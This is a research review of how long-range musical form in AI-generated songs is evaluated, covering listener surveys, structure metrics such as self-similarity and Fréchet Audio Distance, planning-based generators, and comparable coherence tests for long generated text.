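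The 41 listeners had a median of 13 years of musical training. Each heard 40 excerpts in the style of classical string quartets or piano improvisations, all played with the same piano sound. They rated each excerpt from 1 to 7 for stylistic success, aesthetic pleasure, repetition, melody, harmony and rhythm.

Human music in the target styles scored higher than the generated music on all six scales. For string quartets, MAIA Markov and Music Transformer received similar ratings for stylistic success. The Bayes factor was 0.18, so the ratings were about five and a half times as likely if the two systems were equal as if they differed. An ordinary significance test could have failed to find a difference, but it could not have provided evidence that the systems were equal.

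The repetition scale came closest to measuring structure, and the two systems were also about equal on it. MAIA Markov had a built-in plan that repeated bars 1–4 as bars 5–8, whereas Music Transformer had learned from examples to repeat material. But listeners rated how much material came back, not whether it came back at a sensible point. Some thought one Music Transformer excerpt repeated itself too much, while others liked the effect.

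Yin and colleagues had expected aesthetic pleasure to score higher than stylistic success, since they had often heard pleasant short phrases that did not form a coherent style. The two scores were about equal, but the excerpts were too short for this to show that the music was coherent beyond the phrase. Yin and colleagues left open whether their finding about repetition would hold beyond 30 seconds.

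These systems are now old. Suno and Udio, the best-known commercial music generators, produce complete songs with vocals from a written description.

### The survey in which 97% of people failed

In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked which ones AI had generated. Deezer (2025), the streaming service that commissioned the survey, announced that 97% of respondents "couldn't tell the difference" between AI and human music. Deezer labels AI music on its platform and has applied for patents on its detection methods, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

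Two of the tracks were AI-generated and one was real. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the real one was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Deezer's announcement does not give the length of the clips or explain how Ipsos scored the answers, but the journalist Terrence O'Brien reports in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that anyone who got even one of the three tracks wrong counted as having failed.

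Someone who flipped a coin for each track would pass one time in eight, or 12.5% of the time. Only 3% of the participants passed, so they did considerably worse than coin flips. At least two very different explanations fit this figure, if we treat each person's three answers as independent:

- People could not tell the tracks apart at all, but usually assumed that music was human. If they called any track AI one time in five, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, would pass.
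- People were good at identifying two of the tracks but the third fooled nearly everyone. If they were right 90% of the time on each of the first two and 4% of the time on the third, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.04, again 3.2%, would pass.

In the second case, people would be right about 61% of the time on average, so the pass rate alone cannot show how well people recognize AI music. Knowing how many people got each track right would help.

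O'Brien obtained the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. One person classified all three correctly, and 43% of all answers were correct. Several people said that one song was so obviously AI-generated that they suspected a trick and answered that it was human-made, so some wrong answers came from people who had heard the difference.

Like the Oregon and Eastman concerts, the survey is also weakened by its very small sample of music. It polled nine thousand people but used only three rock tracks.

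### Telling Suno songs from human songs

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, tested people on more songs and analysed the reasons they gave for their answers. The study used AI songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025, and human songs by independent artists from a collection assembled in 2019, before Suno existed.

Each participant judged four pairs, each containing one AI song and one human song. Two pairs were random. In the other two, the songs were from the same genre and were very similar according to an automatic audio comparison. Participants could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI, or that they could not tell. A fifth pair, which included Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, was an attention check. The analysis covered 308 people and 1,232 answers.

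In 57% of the answers, people picked one song as AI-generated. Those answers were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which was not reliably better than guessing, and 66% of the time for similar pairs. About 34% of all answers were right. Similar pairs may be easier because listeners can ignore differences in style and concentrate on other differences between the songs.

The songs were between one and a half and four minutes long, so hearing a whole pair took three to eight minutes. People spent an average of 2.98 minutes on each pair, including the time they took to answer, so most of them probably did not hear both songs to the end. Those who spent longer tended to do slightly better, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.06).

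Participants could explain their choices in a comment, and Figueiredo and colleagues sorted the comments into seven topics: vocals, sound, technical aspects, human aspects, genre, lyrics and "modifiers". Form was not a separate topic, although some remarks about it may have come under sound. Vocals came up most often. Participants who chose correctly were more likely to mention vocal, sound or technical cues, such as a robotic voice or the use of stereo. When both songs in a similar pair had lyrics, the success rate rose from 66% to 75%, which also suggests that voices helped listeners identify the AI songs.

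Some people listened for coherence in the lyrics and tended to suspect AI when the lyrics made no sense. However, mentioning lyrics was not associated with correct answers.

The researchers could not control recording quality, so some people may have been comparing a polished production with a home recording. Users had also chosen which Suno songs to post, much as Cope chose which of Emmy's pieces to release. The newest songs date from early 2025, and people might find more recent ones harder to recognize.

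### Which songs people prefer

Figueiredo and colleagues also describe a study by Grötschla and colleagues, who used AI to generate songs to match the style descriptions of songs by independent artists. Listeners generally preferred the AI songs. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), people compared pairs of songs without knowing their sources, and judged songs from Udio and another generator, Riffusion, more realistic than human songs.

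The second study rated songs with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players from the results of their games. The study's own Udio songs scored 1,093, while Udio songs from an earlier collection scored 887. If the scores follow the usual Elo formula, the higher-rated songs would win about 77% of comparisons with the others. Both sets came from the same company's generators, so the result of testing "Udio" depends heavily on which songs the researchers use.

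An overall preference does not show what listeners responded to, because they could dislike a song for its thin recording or for its aimlessness. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) warn in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* that inexperienced listeners may confuse a piece's artistic quality with the audio quality of its recording.

### Asking trained listeners about structure

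Two projects have had trained listeners rate complete songs and score structure separately. In *SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 16 musically trained raters scored 2,399 songs, nearly all of them from Suno, Udio and three other generators. The songs averaged three and a half minutes, and raters had instructions to listen to each one in full. Four raters scored each song from 1 to 5 on coherence, memorability, natural vocal phrasing, clarity of structure and overall musicality.

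This lets raters judge form, which they cannot do from a ten-second clip. But the coherence scale measured smooth transitions, consistent dynamics and a unified emotional tone, and a song can have all of these without any overall direction. The structure scale measured recognizable sections and a logical design, which is closer to global coherence.

Yao and colleagues accept that their scales may overlap heavily, and one of their results shows that this could be a serious problem. They calculated each song's vocal range, the distance between its lowest and highest sung notes, and found that it had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings for clarity of structure. Vocal range could therefore account for almost half of the variation in those ratings, even though rearranging a song's sections would leave its range unchanged. The correlation may arise because better generators produce both wider-ranging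 vocals and clearer structure, or because raters give a song they like high marks for everything.

Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *SongBench*, tried to separate the scales more cleanly. Ten music experts, chosen from 29 candidates, rated 11,717 songs from 1 to 10, with at least three ratings per song. The songs came from several generators, including three versions of Suno, and from human artists. Wu and colleagues then trained a program to predict the experts' ratings and used it to compare eleven generators. These are some of its scores:

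| Generator | Melody | Structure | Overall musicality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffRhythm 2 | 5.16 | 5.02 | 4.15 |
| ACE-Step v1.5 | 6.11 | 6.09 | 5.12 |
| Suno v4.5 | 6.60 | 6.72 | 5.72 |
| Suno v5 | 6.80 | 6.81 | 5.96 |
| Mureka V8 | 6.85 | 6.84 | 6.01 |

For all eleven generators, the scores for melody and structure differ by at most 0.14 points. The generators with the best melodies may also be the best at form, but none stands out for putting good tunes in badly organized songs, the pattern that would show local fluency without global coherence. These scores are a program's predictions, so the experts may have distinguished the two qualities better.

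Researchers could help settle this by playing raters deliberately damaged songs. They could move a song's last chorus into the wrong key, or swap two verses whose order matters, and leave the singing and production alone. If the structure score fell and the others did not, that would be good evidence that the raters were judging form.

### What passing a listening test shows

If listeners cannot tell a generated song from a human one, that is evidence only about the features they used to judge it. Figueiredo's participants relied heavily on voices and recording quality, so a generator could improve its results by improving only the voices, without changing the form of its songs.

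Failing such a test is equally weak evidence about form. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tests software that detects AI music, normally from one random ten-second excerpt per track. The signs it lists include unusual chord progressions, regular patterns in the sound spectrum and notes that no performer could physically play. All of these could appear in a well-organized symphony, and they might be absent from the three-minute piano piece that ends in the wrong key.

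Short clips make the problem much worse because they leave out most of the song's form. Thirty seconds is about 14% of a three-and-a-half-minute song, which is long enough to include the end of a verse and the start of a chorus but too short for listeners to hear whether the chorus comes back.

Listeners may not use the extra evidence in longer clips. Researchers could check this by including human songs with their sections scrambled. If people accepted these as human just as often as the originals, the test would not be measuring form, and an AI song that passed it could be as disorganized as the scrambled ones.

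The tests provide even less information about the system that produced the music. Emmy might have copied a mazurka's plan from Chopin, and a neural generator might have planned its song or reproduced parts of a song in its training data.

Listening tests are most informative about the audience, but even there, researchers can conclude too much from a tie. *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) asked 20 people with at least 11 years of musical education which was written by a human, a sample of Beethoven or a machine's imitation. Nine chose the Beethoven, nine chose the imitation, and two were unsure. The monograph concludes that experts could not reliably distinguish them. But with only 18 definite answers, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion choosing Beethoven runs from about 26% to 74%, so experts in general might pick the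 right sample nearly three quarters of the time.

### Whether fooling ordinary listeners is enough

One reply is that music is for listening to, so if ordinary listeners can't tell machine-made music from human music, the difference doesn't matter. People enjoy human songs without checking their large-scale form, such as whether they end in their opening key, and it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. A Scientific American reporter who wrote about the Suno experiment admitted that an AI song had not been thrilling but added that "most songs don't" thrill either.

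Levinson's concatenationism gives this reply some philosophical support, since on his view a fault listeners never hear takes little away from the music. The argument seems right for background music in a shop or a video.

Indistinguishability does not measure global coherence. Finding out whether a generator can organize three minutes of music still requires another test, even if the answer does not affect sales.

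Ordinary listeners also care about more than the sound. In the Deezer survey, 80% of people wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 40% of those who used streaming services said they would skip such music without listening. These answers do not show that they could hear anything wrong with it. Many people value a song partly because another person made it, which a blind test does not measure.

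Generated music so far makes up only a small share of what people stream. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that a third of new uploads are synthetic but that they account for less than 0.5% of listening. Deezer reported similar figures in 2025 and said that up to 70% of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. Low listening figures are weak evidence about the quality of the music, since unknown human artists also struggle to find an audience and Deezer excludes AI tracks from its recommendations.

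If the standard is music as people use it, the tests should resemble that use. People play a favourite song dozens of times and learn what comes next, so they might notice an aimless middle section on the tenth hearing that they missed on the first. To find out, researchers could give people unlabelled human and AI songs for a few weeks and see which ones they keep playing.

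## Measuring repetition and form in generated music

Listeners' ratings of a piece reflect its voices, its recording quality and the listeners' own taste as well as its form. A program can leave those other factors out and compare every moment of the piece with every other. Most of these programs measure repetition, because it is the easiest part of musical form to detect. But a piece can repeat itself exactly without developing, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the piece is well structured.

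### A self-similarity matrix by hand

Many jazz standards and older popular songs have the form AABA: a section, the same section again, a contrasting one, and then the first once more. Here is a tiny tune in that form, with two bars per section and four notes per bar:

- **Section A:** C D E C, then E F G E
- **Section B:** G E G E, then F F D D

A self-similarity matrix compares each of bars 1 to 8 with every other bar. The score for a pair is the share of the four positions that have the same note in both bars.

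| Bar | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1 (A)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **2 (A)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| **3 (A)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **4 (A)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| **5 (B)** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **6 (B)** | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **7 (A)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
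| **8 (A)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The 1s on the long diagonal come from comparing each bar with itself. The shorter diagonals show the repeats. In the top row, for example, one diagonal starts at bar 3 and another at bar 7, because section A returns there. Section B has no shorter diagonal because it doesn't return.

Programs that analyse recordings use the harmony or timbre of each moment instead of the four notes. They show the result as an image in which repeated sections appear as stripes and stretches of unchanging sound as solid blocks.

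Which stripes appear depends on what the program compares. If the last A moves up to F sharp major, none of its notes match the earlier ones and its stripes vanish. A program that compares the intervals between notes would still find the stripes, since the intervals stay the same. This helps it recognize a theme in a new key, but it would miss the lack of tonal closure.

### Scoring the strongest repeat

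In *The Jazz Transformer on the Front Line*, Wu and Yang (2020) reduced the matrix to a number called the structureness indicator. It relies on an existing measure, fitness, which is high when a segment has close copies that cover much of the piece. They calculated the fitness of every possible segment and took the highest value among segments of a chosen length.

Suppose a segment occurs n times in exact copies, and each copy fills a fraction c of the piece. Fitness is the harmonic mean of (n − 1)/n, which measures the quality of the match, and (n − 1)c, which measures coverage. Subtracting 1 excludes the segment's match with itself. Section A of the tune occurs three times and fills a quarter of it each time, so the two values are 2/3 and 1/2, and the fitness is 0.57.

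Wu and Yang trained a transformer on 409 transcribed jazz solos with their chords. One version learned only from the notes, chords and timing, while another also received markers for phrases, sections and repeats. They compared 50 pieces from each version with the real solos:

| Length of repeated segment | Model without markers | Model with markers | Real jazz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–8 seconds | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
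| 8–15 seconds | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 15 seconds or more | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The markers helped the model repeat short ideas but not long ones. Much of the long-range repetition in the real solos may come from their chords, since jazz musicians usually improvise over a chord sequence that repeats several times. Another of Wu and Yang's measures fits this explanation. In the real solos, 40% of three-chord sequences were unique, compared with 73% in the solos from the model with markers.

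The comparison slightly favours the real solos because they are longer, which leaves more room for long repeats. They last about 100 seconds on average, while the generated pieces were 32 bars long, or 48 seconds at a fairly typical 160 beats per minute. However, Wu and Yang compared one generated piece with a human one of equal length. Repetition in the generated piece disappeared at around 10 seconds, while in the human piece it extended to 20 or 30. Listeners heard a smaller difference, rating the structure of the generated piece 3.14 out of 5 and that of the human piece 3.54.

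The same model did well on a more local test. Given eight bars of a solo, it chose the real continuation from four options 83% of the time. The wrong options came from other solos, so the model may often have been able to identify the right one by its key or style of playing.

### Measuring repetition by compression

A score with a lot of repetition takes less space to describe. *Motifs, Phrases, and Beyond* (Bhandari and Colton, 2024) reviews pattern-finding programs that use this fact, such as COSIATEC. COSIATEC treats each note as a point on a graph of pitch against time and looks for groups of points that recur elsewhere on the graph. It can then store each group once, plus a shift for each further copy.

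The tune has 32 notes. Section A needs eight notes and two shifts, and section B needs another eight notes, for a total of 18 items. The compression ratio is 32/18, or about 1.8.

The table shows how fitness and compression change when the tune changes. The values come from the formulas above and count only the repeats of section A.

| Version | Fitness of section A | Compression ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
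| AABA | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| ABAA | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| AAAA, an exact loop | 0.75 | 2.9 |
| AABA, last A in F sharp major | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| AABA, half the notes in each bar of the last A changed | 0.50 | 1.4 |

The loop gets the highest score on both measures, although it has no contrast or development. The version with a varied return has the lowest compression ratio. Neither measure distinguishes AABA from ABAA, so neither reflects where the contrast comes. The compression ratio also does not reflect the wrong final key, because compression handles a copy six semitones higher like any other shifted copy.

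Wu and Yang partly avoid this problem by treating the score closest to real jazz as the best, so an exact loop would score too high. But a program could still match the human average of 0.35 by taking a passage that fills 27% of a piece, adding one exact copy, and filling the rest with unrelated music.

### Checking boundaries and section labels

If researchers know a song's intended form, they can check whether the music follows it. Suppose sections should change at 16, 32 and 48 seconds, and an analyst who doesn't know the plan marks changes at 17, 30, 40 and 49. With a tolerance of three seconds, precision is 75% because three of the four marks are correct, and recall is 100% because all three boundaries were marked. These are usually summarized by their harmonic mean, the F-measure, which is 86% here.

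Agreement on labels is measured similarly, but with pairs of sections. The form AABA has three matching pairs: the first and second sections, the first and fourth, and the second and fourth. An analyst who hears AABC has found only the first pair, so the recall is one third.

A piece can easily score well on boundary agreement without having distinct sections. Adding a cymbal crash every 16 seconds to a loop would produce clear boundaries in the right places, but the same music would continue after each crash.

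*TOMI* (He, Xia and Wang, 2025) used a label measure that needs no analyst. It takes the average similarity between moments with the same label, subtracts the average similarity between moments with different labels, and divides the result by the pooled standard deviation. The tune scores about 0.5 when compared bar by bar.

This measure also has an odd bias toward sections with little variation. If one bar repeats throughout every A section and another throughout every B section, all the same-label similarities are 1 and all the others are 0. The standard deviation is then zero and the score is infinite. Real recordings always vary a little, so their scores stay finite, but the same bias affects them.

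### Why distances between sets of clips miss form

Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) has long been the default automatic metric for generated audio. It compares a set of generated clips with a set of real ones:

1. A neural network trained on other audio converts each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. The program summarizes the embeddings of each set by their mean μ and covariance Σ, as if they followed a bell-shaped distribution.
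3. It calculates the distance between the two distributions, |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

With only one number per stretch, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation.

This calculation does not use the order of the stretches. VGGish, a network researchers often use for the first step, takes in sound in windows of about one second. If someone cut every generated song at the edges of those windows and shuffled the pieces, the set of embeddings would be identical and so would the FAD. No change to the formula could therefore recover the order from that set.

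*A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (Kader and Karmaker, 2025) describes other weaknesses of FAD. It depends on the choice of network and reference set, and it assumes a bell-shaped distribution that real embeddings often do not follow. Two newer metrics, Kernel Audio Distance and MAUVE Audio Divergence, drop that assumption and agree better with human preferences. They still compare sets of embeddings, so they can only detect form that fits inside one embedding's window.

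A distance between two sets of pieces can measure form if it is computed from descriptions of their form. Atassi (2024), in *Integrating Text-to-Music Models with Language Models*, applied the Fréchet distance to self-similarity matrices. ChatGPT planned pieces two and a half minutes long, and MusicGen, a 2023 model from Meta, turned the plans into sound. Atassi compared 100 of these pieces with 100 that MusicGen made without a plan and 100 from a library of human stock music.

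The endings of the unplanned pieces did not resemble their openings. These pieces had a distance of 0.108 from the human music, compared with 0.086 for the planned pieces. This is modest evidence that planning helps, since Atassi gives no margin of error. Atassi also shrank each matrix to five rows and five columns, so each cell covered half a minute and the comparison could not detect individual phrases.

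The study also shows that a generator can easily produce repetition without form. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely continuations. MusicGen's output was repetitive at a temperature of 0.1, meandered at 1, and was mostly noise at 5.

### From wandering melodies to full songs

*Music Generation by Deep Learning* (2017) described most systems of the time as producing music with "no sense of direction". Music Transformer (2018) represented how far apart events were, which made it easier to repeat a motif at different distances. However, Bhandari and Colton note that in pieces longer than a minute, it strayed from the opening it was given and the overall structure was poor.

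In 2020, OpenAI released Jukebox, which was trained on 1.2 million recordings and generated songs with singing directly as audio. In the *Jukebox* announcement, the developers admitted that the songs were coherent locally but that they did not hear "familiar larger musical structures such as choruses that repeat". The accompanying paper, *Jukebox* (2020), adds that the melodies lacked a question-and-answer form.

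Jukebox's short context was probably part of the problem. The part of the model responsible for long-range structure could process about 24 seconds of music at once, and choruses are often further apart than that. The model also received the lyrics, so it could detect that the words of a chorus had returned, but by then the tune might have been outside its context.

*What is missing in deep music generation?* analysed 909 Chinese pop songs and 348 older American ones to measure what music-generating models lacked. In the Chinese songs, more than half of the phrases repeated immediately. New material usually made up only 15% to 35% of a song and tended to appear near the beginning, about a quarter of the way through, and near the end.

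Each song also had its own small patterns. The researchers predicted the first eight notes of each phrase after removing every similar phrase from the rest of the song. Predictions were most accurate when they gave 70% of the weight to what remained of the song and 30% to all the other songs. A song's phrases therefore share patterns even when the phrases themselves don't repeat, and a matrix that detects only whole repeated sections would miss those patterns.

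The researchers found no repeated phrases in Music Transformer's output, either by listening or by automatic analysis. The output also had more rhythms that appeared only once than real songs did. A second model, which could write only eight bars at a time, did not shape its phrases towards an ending. In real songs, the tonic was the last note of 35% of phrases and made up about 20% of notes elsewhere, but in the model's phrases it stayed between 20% and 21% throughout.

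These results describe older systems. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that closed commercial systems, and then open models, began generating full songs with verses and choruses. In many current systems, a language model plans a coarse structure and a second model produces the audio.

### Systems that plan first

TOMI makes electronic music by arranging existing clips. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, writes a plan for which clip goes in which section, on which instrument track, and with what changes. If the plan uses a section twice, the music is identical both times.

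He et al. generated 32 pieces with TOMI and 32 with each of three alternatives, and gave every system the order of sections. The table shows the results for one version each of FAD and the label measure.

| System | FAD (lower is better) | Label measure (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TOMI | 3.51 | 0.36 |
| MusicGen | 5.31 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o without TOMI's format for plans | 5.84 | 0.10 |
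| TOMI's format with random choices | 6.92 | 0.22 |

Random choices in TOMI's format produced a higher label score than either MusicGen or GPT-4o without the format. Much of TOMI's advantage on this measure therefore seems to come from its format, which makes reuse easy, and some from GPT-4o's choices. The random pieces had the worst FAD, perhaps because clashing clips sound wrong within any single second.

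*ProGress* (Ni-Hahn, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Schenker's theory to generate music. A neural network trained on phrases from Bach chorales generates short phrases, and a set of rules filters out the bad ones. The program then joins phrases to fit a template from Schenkerian analysis that guarantees tonal closure, such as one phrase in the home key, one in the dominant, and one back in the home key.

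In a survey of 45 people, ProGress scored higher than Bach for enjoyment, and listeners reported fewer weird or bad moments in its music. Ni-Hahn and colleagues suggest that Bach's harmony was more adventurous. Their questions covered enjoyment, preference, odd moments and whether a human wrote the piece, so the results give little evidence of whether anyone heard the three-part plan.

Cao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Cyclic Generation*, use a plan that the system writes itself. One model sketches a whole piano piece by specifying the notes at two points in each bar, and another fills in the detail. For two-minute pieces, the output came close to human music on four statistics:

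| Measure | Human music | Anchored Cyclic Generation | Music Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of pitches (entropy in bits) | 2.20 | 2.43 | 3.49 |
| Variety of note lengths (entropy in bits) | 1.06 | 1.03 | 3.19 |
| Share of notes that fit the key | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Melodic smoothness, based on large leaps | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

None of these four metrics measures form. Shuffling the bars would leave the first three unchanged and alter the fourth only where one bar meets the next. If the last five seconds of a three-minute piece in C major moved to F sharp major, the share of notes that fit the key would fall by only about two percentage points.

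Removing the sketch is a better test of planning. Another language model rated the two-minute pieces 3.17 out of 5 with the sketch and 2.92 without it, and rated human music 3.55. This suggests that the sketch helps, although the rating also covered melody, rhythm and arrangement.

*RPPNet* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates melodies in two stages. The first plans a chain of groups, each with one to three notes and a given rhythm and contour, and the second chooses the pitches. Fifteen listeners rated the structure of its 32-bar melodies at 6.77 out of 10, compared with 5.57 and 5.31 for two earlier systems that worked bar by bar, and 7.45 for human melodies. The rating fell to 6.01 when the researchers trained the system on random groupings, so the choice of groupings seems to matter.

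Among models that generate complete songs, the open model *Muse* (2026) lets users control the structure explicitly, and *LeVo 2* (2026) represents a song at several levels. The strongest commercial systems are harder to study because companies often disclose little about how they work, but outsiders can still analyse the songs. SongBench rated Suno v5 above the open ACE-Step v1.5 for structure, but its structure scores hardly differed from its melody scores.

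### How researchers evaluate long-range form

Researchers rarely evaluate these systems with the same measure of form, so the systems can't be ranked directly. One way to check any metric is to ask whether its value would change if someone reordered a song's sections while keeping the transitions smooth.

| System | Main measures | Effect of rearranging sections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TOMI | FAD, label measure, listener ratings | Little or none on the first two; ratings might change |
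| ProGress | Listener ratings of enjoyment, preference, human authorship and odd moments | Only if listeners noticed |
| Anchored Cyclic Generation | Note statistics, ratings by a language model and by listeners | Little on the statistics; ratings might change |
| RPPNet | Prediction loss, a structure statistic, listener ratings including structure | Probably small on the loss; ratings might change |
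| *Muse* | Lyric alignment, style similarity, audio quality | Lyric alignment would suffer because the words had moved |

The surveys report that the field lacks a standard way to evaluate generated music. Kader and Karmaker list several checks on the structure of scores, including irregular chords, consistent rhythm and repeated patterns, but say their use is not standardized. Lerch and colleagues conclude that inconsistent evaluation makes it "essentially impossible" to compare results between studies, and that researchers often treat evaluation as an afterthought. Modrzejewski and colleagues found no standard evaluation protocol as of October 2026, particularly for full songs with lyrics.

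Bhandari and Colton give two examples of how limited the evidence can be, even for systems designed to improve structure. One model for music lasting several minutes was evaluated mainly by prediction loss and by inspecting parts of the network, without a listening test. Another system, MorpheuS, which takes repeated patterns from an existing piece, was assessed only by informal listening.

A standard evaluation could start with altered human songs. A useful metric should give a worse score when someone loops one section, shuffles the sections or moves the ending to another key, but it should not penalize a section that returns with variations. No single measure discussed here passes all four tests, so researchers would need to report several.

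### Whether a supplied plan counts

*Sampling Variations of Lead Sheets* (2017) imposed a structure that it described as "external to the statistical model" and used the model to fill it in. A song made this way can be coherent even if the model can't organize one on its own.

ProGress clearly relies on a supplied plan. The neural network writes every phrase in the home key, and the program later transposes the middle one to the dominant. The network therefore plays no part in leaving the home key or returning to it. In Atassi's system, ChatGPT chose the form, and MusicGen received 15 seconds of an earlier part whenever that part had to return, so the two models organized the piece together.

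Human songwriters also use ready-made forms such as AABA and still get credit for their songs, but a good songwriter adapts the music to its place in the form. *What is missing in deep music generation?* reports that the final chords of sections differ from those of other phrases, so pasting interchangeable phrases into a template does not reproduce real songs. Researchers could test whether a generator contributes some organization of its own by giving it a plan and checking whether it writes the end of a chorus differently from the middle.

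A user who supplies lyrics with section tags decides when the chorus comes and usually repeats its words, so the generator only has to learn that the same words under the same tag should have the same tune. It still has to connect two distant passages, which Jukebox often failed to do. To find out how much the tags contribute, researchers could remove them, put the chorus's words under a verse tag, or ask for a long instrumental piece with no section plan.

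Anchored Cyclic Generation and RPPNet deserve more of the credit for how their music is organized, because they learned to write their own plans. Zhang and colleagues also tested RPPNet with plans extracted from real melodies. Listeners rated the structure of the resulting music 6.51, compared with 6.77 when RPPNet used its own plans, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). RPPNet's plans therefore seem to work about as well as human ones. Both versions scored below the human melodies, perhaps because the plans record rhythm and contour but not exact pitch, so they cannot require a theme to return on the same notes.

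Researchers could test a generator that has no separate plan by replacing the opening theme, letting the model continue for two minutes, and checking which theme comes back. If the new theme returns in many such trials, the model must be carrying information forward from the opening, even if nobody can find an explicit plan.

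## Tests of consistency across long generated texts

The shuffle test is the text counterpart of experiments with scrambled music. A program receives a document and a copy with the sentences in random order, and must pick the original. *Modeling Local Coherence* (Barzilay and Lapata, 2008) introduced the test and a method for passing it.

### The entity grid

Their method follows the people and things that a text mentions. Take these four sentences:

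1. Anna bought a violin.
2. The violin had a crack.
3. A repairer filled the crack.
4. The repairer worked quickly.

An entity grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity. S means that the entity is the subject of the sentence, O that it is the object, and a dash that it is absent. (A fourth symbol, X, covers other roles.)

| Sentence | Anna | Violin | Crack | Repairer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
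| 1 | S | O | – | – |
| 2 | – | S | O | – |
| 3 | – | – | O | S |
| 4 | – | – | – | S |

Each column contains three transitions from one sentence to the next, which makes 12 in all. In three of them the entity appears in both sentences: the violin goes from object to subject, the crack stays an object, and the repairer stays a subject. Putting the sentences in the order 2, 4, 1, 3 leaves no such transitions. The program learns from examples which mixture of transitions is typical of well-ordered text.

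The grid detects whether neighbouring sentences are about the same things, but not whether they contradict each other. If the second sentence became "The violin had no crack", every cell would stay the same, even though the text also describes a repairer filling the crack.

### Shuffling larger blocks

By 2021, the best programs scored about 93% on the shuffle test's standard set of *Wall Street Journal* articles. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the shuffle test. It reached 97.8% after ten minutes on a single graphics chip. The researchers doubted it had learned to measure coherence in general, because a model trained on shuffled text can learn the telltale signs of shuffling, such as an article that opens with "they".

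Laban and colleagues proposed banning any training on shuffled text. They used GPT-2, a 2019 model, to calculate the probability of the original and shuffled versions of each text, and labeled the less probable one as shuffled. Both versions contain the same words, so this comparison avoids most of the variation between pieces that makes average loss a noisy measure of tonal closure.

They also made the test harder by shuffling blocks of several sentences while keeping the order within each block. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

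| Sentences per block | People, news | GPT-2, news | GPT-2, legal texts | GPT-2, Reddit stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 98.7 | 89.5 |
| 3 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 94.5 | 53.8 |

GPT-2 scored close to chance on the Reddit stories when blocks of five sentences were shuffled. This may be because there were fewer local faults to detect, not because GPT-2 was bad at large-scale order in particular. The documents had at most 20 sentences, so shuffling single sentences could create 19 wrong joins, while shuffling blocks of five could create only three. People stayed accurate but took about 40% longer on blocks of three to five sentences than on smaller ones. The human scores come from only a few readers, including some of the researchers.

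Newer models do better with suitable instructions. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026), two language models given prompts written for judging coherence detected all nine kinds of damage in the experiment, at least when the damage was most severe.

### Planting a plot hole

A text can have its sentences in a sensible order and still contradict itself. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a test from old fairy tales, myths and other short stories in which they had planted a contradiction. Suppose that a miller's daughter can't swim, and a fisherman has to save her at the end. Their method would work like this:

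1. A language model divides the story into three acts and lists facts from the first, such as the daughter's inability to swim. It keeps facts that matter moderately to the later plot.
2. A model rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false. The daughter is now a strong swimmer and escapes across the river.
3. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. The daughter can't swim in act one, and swims the river in act three.
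4. A model checks that the changed lines really contradict the opening, and then at least three people check it too.

People accepted about 70% of the results, which gave 207 flawed stories to mix with 207 originals. The flawed stories are close to a local match for the originals, since their last two acts agree with each other and conflict only with the first. The match is imperfect because a language model edited only the flawed stories, and a detector might notice the editing. In a second task, Ahuja and colleagues also required models to point to the conflicting sentences, to check whether they had found the right error.

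The next table shows how often models and people correctly said whether a story had a plot hole. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Reader | Stories averaging 731 words | Stories averaging 2,703 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1, medium reasoning | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 56% |
| English students | 76% | not tested |

On the longer stories, o1 scored 53% when it also had to locate the contradiction. A program that always answered "no error" would have scored 51%.

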